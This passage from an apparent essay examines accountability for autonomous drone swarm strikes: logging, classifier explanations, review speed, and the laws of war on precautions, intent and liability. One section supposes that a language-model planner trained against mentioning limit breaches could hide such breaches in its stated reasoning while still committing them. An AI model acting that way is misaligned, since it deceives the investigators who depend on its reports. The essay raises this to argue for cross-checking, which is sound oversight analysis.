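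Oktenli considers a tamper-proof record necessary, because an honest investigation cannot start from a record that someone may have rewritten. But he argues that it is not sufficient, because it cannot show that the swarm's observations were accurate. An enemy could gradually distort a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks. The logs would be consistent and the probabilities would look orderly, even though the swarm was wrong about its surroundings.

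For example, an enemy might spend a month towing dummy launchers along farm roads. If engineers update the classifier with images from recent missions, they may train it to associate those roads with launchers. When a drone later attacks a tractor on one of them, its log might accurately record 92 per cent confidence and full agreement from neighbouring drones.

Records are better at revealing errors that begin inside the swarm than deceptions that come from outside it. In the earlier case of two drones that passed the same weak evidence back and forth until one reached 84 per cent, a log of where each reading came from would show that the figure rested on only two looks at the tractor. But to discover that the vehicles on the farm road were dummies, investigators would need a source outside the swarm, such as a soldier who had walked up to one. Oktenli therefore wants the record-keeping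 duty to cover the integrity of the data the swarm relies on, as well as the consistency of its logs. This seems right, though it would be much harder to do than sealing a file.

### Explaining a classifier's mistake

Even a true picture and a complete log may leave the classifier's mistake unexplained. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) examines what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable. In Spazian and colleagues' summary of the study, how well people understand a system depends partly on their abilities and the setting in which they use it, and neither predictability nor understandability is a fixed property of the machine. An engineer with a week and a laboratory may therefore be able to explain a decision that baffled the operator.

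UNIDIR (2022) looked at the available methods in a report on the interfaces between people and autonomous weapons. One of the most popular is LIME, which makes small changes to an input and observes how the output changes. Suppose a classifier gave the tractor a 97 per cent chance of being a launcher, and engineers hide parts of the image:

| Part hidden | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% |
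| Wheels | 96% |
| Road behind the tractor | 90% |
| Raised front loader | 40% |

These invented figures suggest that the raised loader caused most of the mistake, perhaps because it resembles a launch tube. That is a useful clue, but the engineers still would not know how the network had come to treat a loader as a tube. The patch they used to hide the loader might also have caused part of the drop to 40 per cent, since the classifier's training images probably included no tractor with a grey square on it. UNIDIR notes that LIME has at times proved unreliable. The engineers also could not run this test without the original image.

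UNIDIR also found that most people who are not machine-learning experts cannot follow such tools, and that nobody has settled what makes an explanation good enough. A plain number is not much better, because an operator told that something is 87 per cent likely to be a legitimate target still has to work out what the other 13 per cent means.

Explanations can also persuade people without making their judgments more accurate. "Black Box Warfare", a study whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, tested a replica of a real AI targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations made them less averse to it. This distrust differs from the automation bias in the earlier drone experiments, perhaps because these participants were deciding about lethal strikes.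 Reducing distrust is good if the advice is right, but a convincing explanation for a wrong target could get people killed. Such an explanation could also persuade investigators after a strike.

Article 36, the group Moyes leads, argues that a legal requirement of "explicability" would prohibit some kinds of system and make it easier to hold people accountable. Many classifiers could pass if engineers only had to identify which parts of an image mattered, but probably few neural networks would meet a standard that required engineers to show why those parts mattered.

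Engineers may not need to know why the classifier made one mistake before the next mission. They could run 1,000 pictures of tractors with raised loaders through it. If it labelled 300 of them as launchers, the commander would have good grounds to stop using it near farms, even if nobody knew why it mislabelled them.

### Reasons written by a language model

A planner that wrote down its reasons in ordinary language might solve much of this problem. Language models do write such reasoning, and they have begun to help direct drones. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for "orchestrator" software that lets people command mixed groups of drones in plain language (Defense One, *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, 2026). In November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software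 to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

Language models have a narrow known role in drone swarms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have any authority over targeting. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has gone further in civilian work, with a language model that plans search-and-rescue flights. There seems to be no public evidence of a language model dividing targets among armed drones during an attack.

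An error in translating a commander's order into instructions for the drones can be enough to cause a bad strike. Suppose a commander says, "Hit the launchers by the river and stay clear of the farm", and the model draws the farm's boundary 100 metres short. The drones' logs would show that they complied with the boundary they received. Investigators would find the mistake only if they also had a record of the spoken order and the model's translation of it.

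If a language model planned the attack, its written reasoning could be misleading. For instance, if trainers penalised the model whenever its reasoning mentioned going outside the mission limits, it might learn to leave out the mention and still go outside them. Investigators should therefore compare what the model wrote with what the drones did, and rerun the model with altered inputs to see whether its stated reasons affected its plan.

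Like software, people don't always report their own reasons accurately. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) makes this comparison in discussing the limits of human deliberation. An officer may sincerely give a reason for a strike that only came to mind afterwards. This is a fair reason not to demand perfect explanations from software, but it does not make a model's explanation more trustworthy.

### Learning in time for the next attack

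An army that learns a swarm's plans only after an attack can supervise the swarm's continued use, but not the attack itself. It can read the records, correct the software, tighten the limits or withdraw the weapon. A medicines regulator supervises the sale of a drug in the same sense when it withdraws the drug after reports of side effects, though this doesn't help the patients who have already taken it.

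For this kind of supervision to work, the review has to be fast compared with the rate at which the swarm flies. If flights continue while investigators examine a bad strike, the number of further bad strikes to expect is

missions per day × days of review × chance of a bad strike per mission

Suppose one mission in 50 goes badly wrong.

| Missions per day | Review takes 14 days | Review takes 1 day |
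|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 28 | 2 |

At 20 missions a day, the army would have to finish the review and act on it within six hours to keep the expected number of further bad strikes down to 0.1. At two missions a day, it would have two and a half days.

The formula assumes that somebody notices the bad strike immediately. If reviewers examine only one mission in ten, and nobody else reports the damage, an average of 500 missions will take place before they examine a bad one. By then ten missions will have gone wrong. At 20 missions a day, the review will not begin for 25 days.

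Reviewing every mission would take many people, but perhaps not an impossible number. If each review takes six hours, 20 missions a day would occupy 15 analysts working eight-hour days. Swarmer's software has supported more than 100 combat missions a day on average, which would require at least 75 analysts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones. These are not necessarily for swarms, but if they all flew once, in groups of ten, reviewing the 6,000 missions would take about 20 person-years. A large army could staff that, but it would have more trouble recovering usable records from exploded drones, and six hours may be far too short for a difficult case.

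Software can check every log for signs of trouble, such as two warheads sent to one target or a drone that kept changing its classification of a target. Analysts could then start with the most suspicious missions. They would still have to examine some of the others, because the software would miss faults its engineers had not thought of.

The army could also suspend flights after one suspicious strike. Only the swarms already in the air and out of contact could then repeat the mistake, however long the review took. But an army under attack may be unwilling to stop using a weapon for two weeks over a destroyed tractor. It might accept a narrower suspension, such as banning the swarm from farmland but still using it at sea.

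Correcting the software takes time too. A new version may behave differently in ways unrelated to the original mistake, so the old test results no longer fully apply, and testers would have to repeat the 150 or so failure-free flights. A hurried correction can also fail, as the pause added after the first Patriot shootdown did. Even a successful correction removes only one fault and leaves the others. In UNIDIR's announcement of a later study on bad data, Holland Michel called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

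Longo recommends designing logs for learning as well as for assigning blame, so that reviewers can tell a lack of skill from a deliberate violation or a reasonable mistake. Operators who expect every log to lead to punishment have a reason to record as little as they can. Longo also uses the term "transparency fallacy" for explanations that come without a reviewer or a remedy. An army commits a version of this fallacy if it keeps perfect records of every attack but nobody reads them before the next launch, or whoever reads them has no authority to ground the swarm.

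## Do legal duties and blame attach to a decision made before launch?

If a strike goes wrong and nobody could see or stop the swarm at the time, whether anyone broke the law depends on what people knew and did before they launched it. The laws of war already place many duties on the people who plan attacks. Criminal blame is harder to assign, because courts usually need proof that a particular person intended the harm or knew it would happen.

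### What Article 57 requires

The main list of duties is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In plain terms, attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that a target is military
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid harm to civilians, or at least minimise it
- not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage
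- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or is specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Michael Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, gives an example that fits the earlier order to hunt rocket launchers. If an army can spare an uncrewed aircraft that could narrow down where the enemy is, the commander must use it before sending an autonomous weapon. The commander need not use the aircraft if it would run too great a risk or could save more civilians elsewhere.

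Lawyers judge proportionality by what the attacker reasonably expected. Schmitt writes that if a commander expected five civilian deaths and the strike killed fifteen, the attack was still proportionate as long as five was not excessive. This test suits a decision made before launch, but a lot then depends on how good the commander's forecast is. Attackers must also generally take more care when civilians face more risk, according to *Principle of precautions*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

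### Cancelling an attack nobody can see

An operator who sees a swarm turning towards a school bus must try to stop it. If the link is down, the operator can neither see the turn nor stop the swarm. In remarks published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, a speaker at a legal round table said that the duty to take precautions usually applies until an attack is carried out, and sometimes during it, but binds only people with the authority and practical ability to take them. On that reading, an operator who is cut off does not break the rule by failing to cancel the attack.

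The treaty does not specify to whom the problem must become apparent. A drone's camera might show people beside a launcher when no person is watching. Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis that software may one day do as well as a person. The ICRC insists that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that judgement. Both sides could probably accept a drone that holds fire whenever it detects a bystander, because a person made that rule, but they would disagree about a drone that decided how many bystanders would make an attack unlawful.

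An artillery crew can't recall a shell either, and firing one is often lawful. But a shell lands within a minute or two, while a swarm may fly for hours. The law is probably best read as requiring a commander who gives up the ability to cancel an attack to check more beforehand, and to use a weapon that can be recalled if it would do the job as well. Schmitt, who defends autonomous weapons, accepts much of this. He thinks the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians, achieve the same result and put its operator at no significant risk. Under heavy jamming, however, a piloted drone may never reach the target, so this rule would often let the commander send the swarm.

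### One attack or many

Suppose a swarm destroys five launchers. Four stand in empty fields, and the fifth is beside a house where the commander expects four civilians to die. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander weighs four deaths against five launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs those deaths against one launcher, and may have to leave it alone. Counting the mission as one attack therefore lets the launchers in empty fields help justify a strike that might not be justified on its own.

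*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds this question unsettled. Protocol I forbids attackers from treating clearly separate targets in a town as a single target. Some lawyers might conclude that a swarm sent against several separate targets without human approval is indiscriminate. Others might accept it if the targets belong to one larger military objective, such as a rocket battalion.

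Legal duties and blame also depend on when an attack begins. If it begins only when a drone selects a target, the duty to verify arises when no person is involved, and a commander could claim merely to have launched some aircraft. The ICRC avoids this problem by holding that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon. It cites the rules on landmines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays the mine. The ICRC also counts each target the weapon engages as a separate attack.

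This is the most protective answer, but it is demanding for commanders, particularly on long flights. Bo and colleagues note that nobody has settled how far ahead a person can judge proportionality.

### Who is bound, and who reviews the weapon

More than 170 states have joined Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not. This makes little difference to the duties described above, because they are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

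Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, or a new method of using weapons, would break the law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends. Bo and colleagues say that Article 36 binds only members of the treaty. Schmitt argues that custom requires every state to review a new weapon before using it, but not necessarily a new method. On his view, a state outside the treaty would have to review a swarm's drones and software, which are a weapon, but might not have to review a plan to use several swarms to stop all traffic in and out of a town, which is a method. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

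Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They generally do not judge proportionality, which depends on the particular attack, so a swarm that passes its review may still be unlawful to launch over a village. The review can help assign blame later. If its findings lead the weapon's manual to warn against using the swarm near farms, the warning is evidence of what a commander who ignored it knew.

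Schmitt says a significant modification needs a new review, but Bo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to identify one. A change to the composition rule should surely count, given how much such a change altered the risk to the tractor in the earlier five-drone example. Lieber Institute contributor Burak Oktenli wants a commander's legal adviser to understand the rule too, because a court will eventually ask who decided and on what basis. Outsiders may never learn what the reviewers concluded, since states do not have to publish the findings.

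### Schmitt's case that the launcher remains responsible

A Human Rights Watch report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and argued that there was no fair way to hold anyone responsible for what they did. Schmitt, then a professor at the US Naval War College, replied that someone always decides how to program the weapon and where to send it. He argues that an operator who sends a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers into a place where they mingle commits a war crime, and so does a commander who orders it, even if neither sees the victims.

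Schmitt also thinks people can make much of the proportionality judgement in advance. They could set a low limit on civilian harm for each type of target and adjust it as the war changes. Software might then raise the limit somewhat if it found a group of tanks instead of one, because destroying a tank in a group brings a greater advantage. He concedes that machines are unlikely to make robust judgements of military advantage soon, but notes that the law requires commanders to act reasonably, not perfectly.

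Schmitt is right that launching a weapon is a human decision with legal consequences. A commander who released the Bakhmut drones over a field full of farmers could hardly blame the software. But his clearest examples involve people who program a weapon to commit crimes or use one that cannot distinguish targets at all. He says less about a swarm that distinguishes targets well in tests and then makes a mistake.

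### Castellanos-Jankiewicz's case that unobserved attacks escape

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the laws of war treat each attack as the result of one decision, whereas a swarm's choices come from many machines interacting. Criminal law also requires intent connected to a specific attack. He therefore thinks a prosecution is unlikely if a commander launches a swarm that kills someone unforeseeably while nobody is watching. He accepts that such an attack could still violate the duty to verify targets, but expects that nobody would be held responsible.

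He makes the same criticism of the government experts' report, which covers human control before and during use. Once jamming begins, liability depends only on what people did before launch, when they had shown the software a type of target but never the actual one.

The point about distinct decisions is weaker than the point about intent. Bombing raids also involve many people and choices, and a launch order is about as distinct as any decision in war. His main example, the drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, is also imperfect. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. But under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. The choice of target may therefore have been criminal regardless of what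 the software did next, unless the station was a military objective, for instance because it supplied the army.

His argument is much stronger when the chosen category is lawful and the software misapplies it.

### A strike within the limits

Suppose a commander uses the earlier sample order, which covers ten drones, 16 square kilometres and 40 minutes, but lets the drones keep attacking without a link. Jamming cuts the link after ten minutes. In the thirty-first minute, a drone mistakes a tractor for a launcher and kills six farm workers on its trailer. The swarm has stayed within the area and time limit, and its software classified the tractor as a permitted type of target.

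Suppose also that the image classifier mistook 2 per cent of tractors for launchers in tests, and that the commander knew this and expected about five tractors in the area. If the drones classify each tractor once and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent.

The operator is least to blame, because they neither knew about the tractor nor could have saved it. The case would be harder if the link had worked and the operator had watched without pressing the button. Bo and colleagues find disagreement over whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing a war crime. Protocol I requires states to punish serious violations that result from failing to act when there was a duty to do so, but the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the operator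 recognised the tractor, which could be difficult because people watching drones often believe the software.

Whether the commander is to blame depends on what he or she knew at launch. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the ICRC and several international tribunals have read to include recklessness, meaning deliberately taking an unjustified risk.

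| The commander at launch | War crime under Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Was practically certain the swarm would hit them | Yes | Yes |
| Knew of the 10 per cent risk and accepted it | Possibly, if the risk was unjustified | Probably not, though scholars disagree |
| Carelessly failed to read the test report | No | No |

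So the commander in this case would probably escape conviction at the International Criminal Court. The bottom row also shows a bad incentive, because a commander who never reads the report is safer from prosecution than one who reads it and launches anyway. National law can partly correct this, since some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence and others can discipline a careless officer.

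A commander who launches one such mission accepts a 10 per cent risk of hitting a tractor. If the army flies 50 of these missions, the chance that at least one hits a tractor is over 99 per cent, so whoever plans the campaign can be practically certain that civilians will die by mistake. It is unclear whether a court would treat that near-certainty as intent, since the planner could not know which mission would go wrong.

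### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems to avoid the problem of intent. It makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew, or should have known, that those forces were committing or about to commit them. The commander must also have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them to the authorities. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent. The standard is higher for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

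But Article 28 makes commanders liable only for crimes committed by their subordinates. A drone is not a subordinate in this sense, because a machine can't commit a crime. If the operator did nothing criminal, the commander isn't liable under the article, even if he or she should have known that the classifier was bad. The article would apply if, for example, a junior officer deliberately sent the swarm against farm workers and the commander ignored the warning signs.

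### The state and the manufacturer

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even if no individual has been convicted. Whether the state must have been at fault depends on the rule it broke. Governments disagree about accidents. The United States has said that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland has said that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and the harm they cause, including when a weapon malfunctions.

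The American position is less convincing for the tractor than for a broken motor, because the classifier performed as it had in tests and the army used it knowing its error rate. A claimant could also avoid the dispute by showing that the army failed to take a feasible precaution, such as sending a scout over the farmland first. If the state broke the law, it would owe full reparation and might have to give assurances that it would not repeat the violation.

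The manufacturer is harder to hold responsible. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals. An engineer or executive could be guilty of assisting a war crime, but the Rome Statute generally requires that they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and selling a weapon with a known 2 per cent error rate is far from enough to show that purpose. A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless the company was acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. The state may still be responsible for failing to review the product properly.

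If the company had hidden tests showing a 30 per cent error rate, it would probably be more to blame than the commander it misled. Convicting its staff of a war crime would still be hard, so a civil lawsuit would be more promising. American courts give military contractors a defence if they followed reasonably precise specifications that the government had approved and warned the government of any dangers that they knew about and it did not. A company that concealed its test results would have trouble using that defence.

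### Why blame is hard to pin down

Vincent Boulanin and his co-authors at SIPRI give four reasons why accountability is difficult, and the tractor case involves all of them. States disagree about what the law requires, including how much a commander must know about the software. The weapon is unpredictable, which reopens old arguments about whether taking a risk is a crime. Many people contribute to the result, from the engineers who trained the classifier to the officer who deleted the rule about the link, and each may reasonably have relied on the others. Investigators may not be able to find out what happened inside the software, although good digital logs could make some investigations easier than they are with ordinary weapons.

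States could reduce some of these difficulties without a new court or a new crime. Bo and colleagues want states to specify who must do what at each stage, and what knowledge and care is expected of each person. Before launching the swarm, a commander could be required to sign a statement of the classifier's error rate, the number of civilians expected in the area and the reason for allowing attacks without a link. A commander who signed could not later claim ignorance of these facts. The signed statement would make recklessness or negligence easier to prove under laws that recognise either as a basis for the charge, though accepting a 10 per cent risk would still not amount to intent.

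### Making states and companies pay

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. A strict version would make a state pay whenever its swarm killed a civilian by mistake, without proof that anyone was at fault. A 1972 space convention set a precedent by making a state that launches an object liable for damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

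Under such a rule, the farm workers' families would not have to prove what the commander intended, and the dispute between the United States and Switzerland would matter much less. But someone would still have to establish whose drone it was, and a government at war may refuse to pay its enemy's citizens. The families might have to wait for a peace settlement to be paid, or might never be paid.

Payments would also deter a government more the larger they were relative to the value it placed on a mission. If the state owed $200,000 for each death, a 10 per cent chance of killing six people would add $120,000 to the expected cost of a mission. A government that thought destroying the launchers was worth millions would keep flying such missions.

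Company liability would work best against faults that the manufacturer knows about and the army cannot easily find. A company that might have to pay for hidden defects has good reason to test for raised loaders and disclose the results. It has much less influence over where a commander sends the swarm, and it would probably ask the government to cover its losses before signing a contract. Making the company liable for everything could also let commanders blame the software for their own bad orders. A sensible rule would hold the company liable for defects and concealment, and the state liable for the decision to launch.

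Neither kind of payment gives anyone control over the attack. Liability can protect civilians only if the prospect of paying leads someone to take precautions before launch, such as sending a scout, choosing a smaller area or restoring the rule that stops the drones when the link fails. If the government decides that paying is cheaper than taking precautions, it will launch the swarm with the same orders and the same 10 per cent risk.
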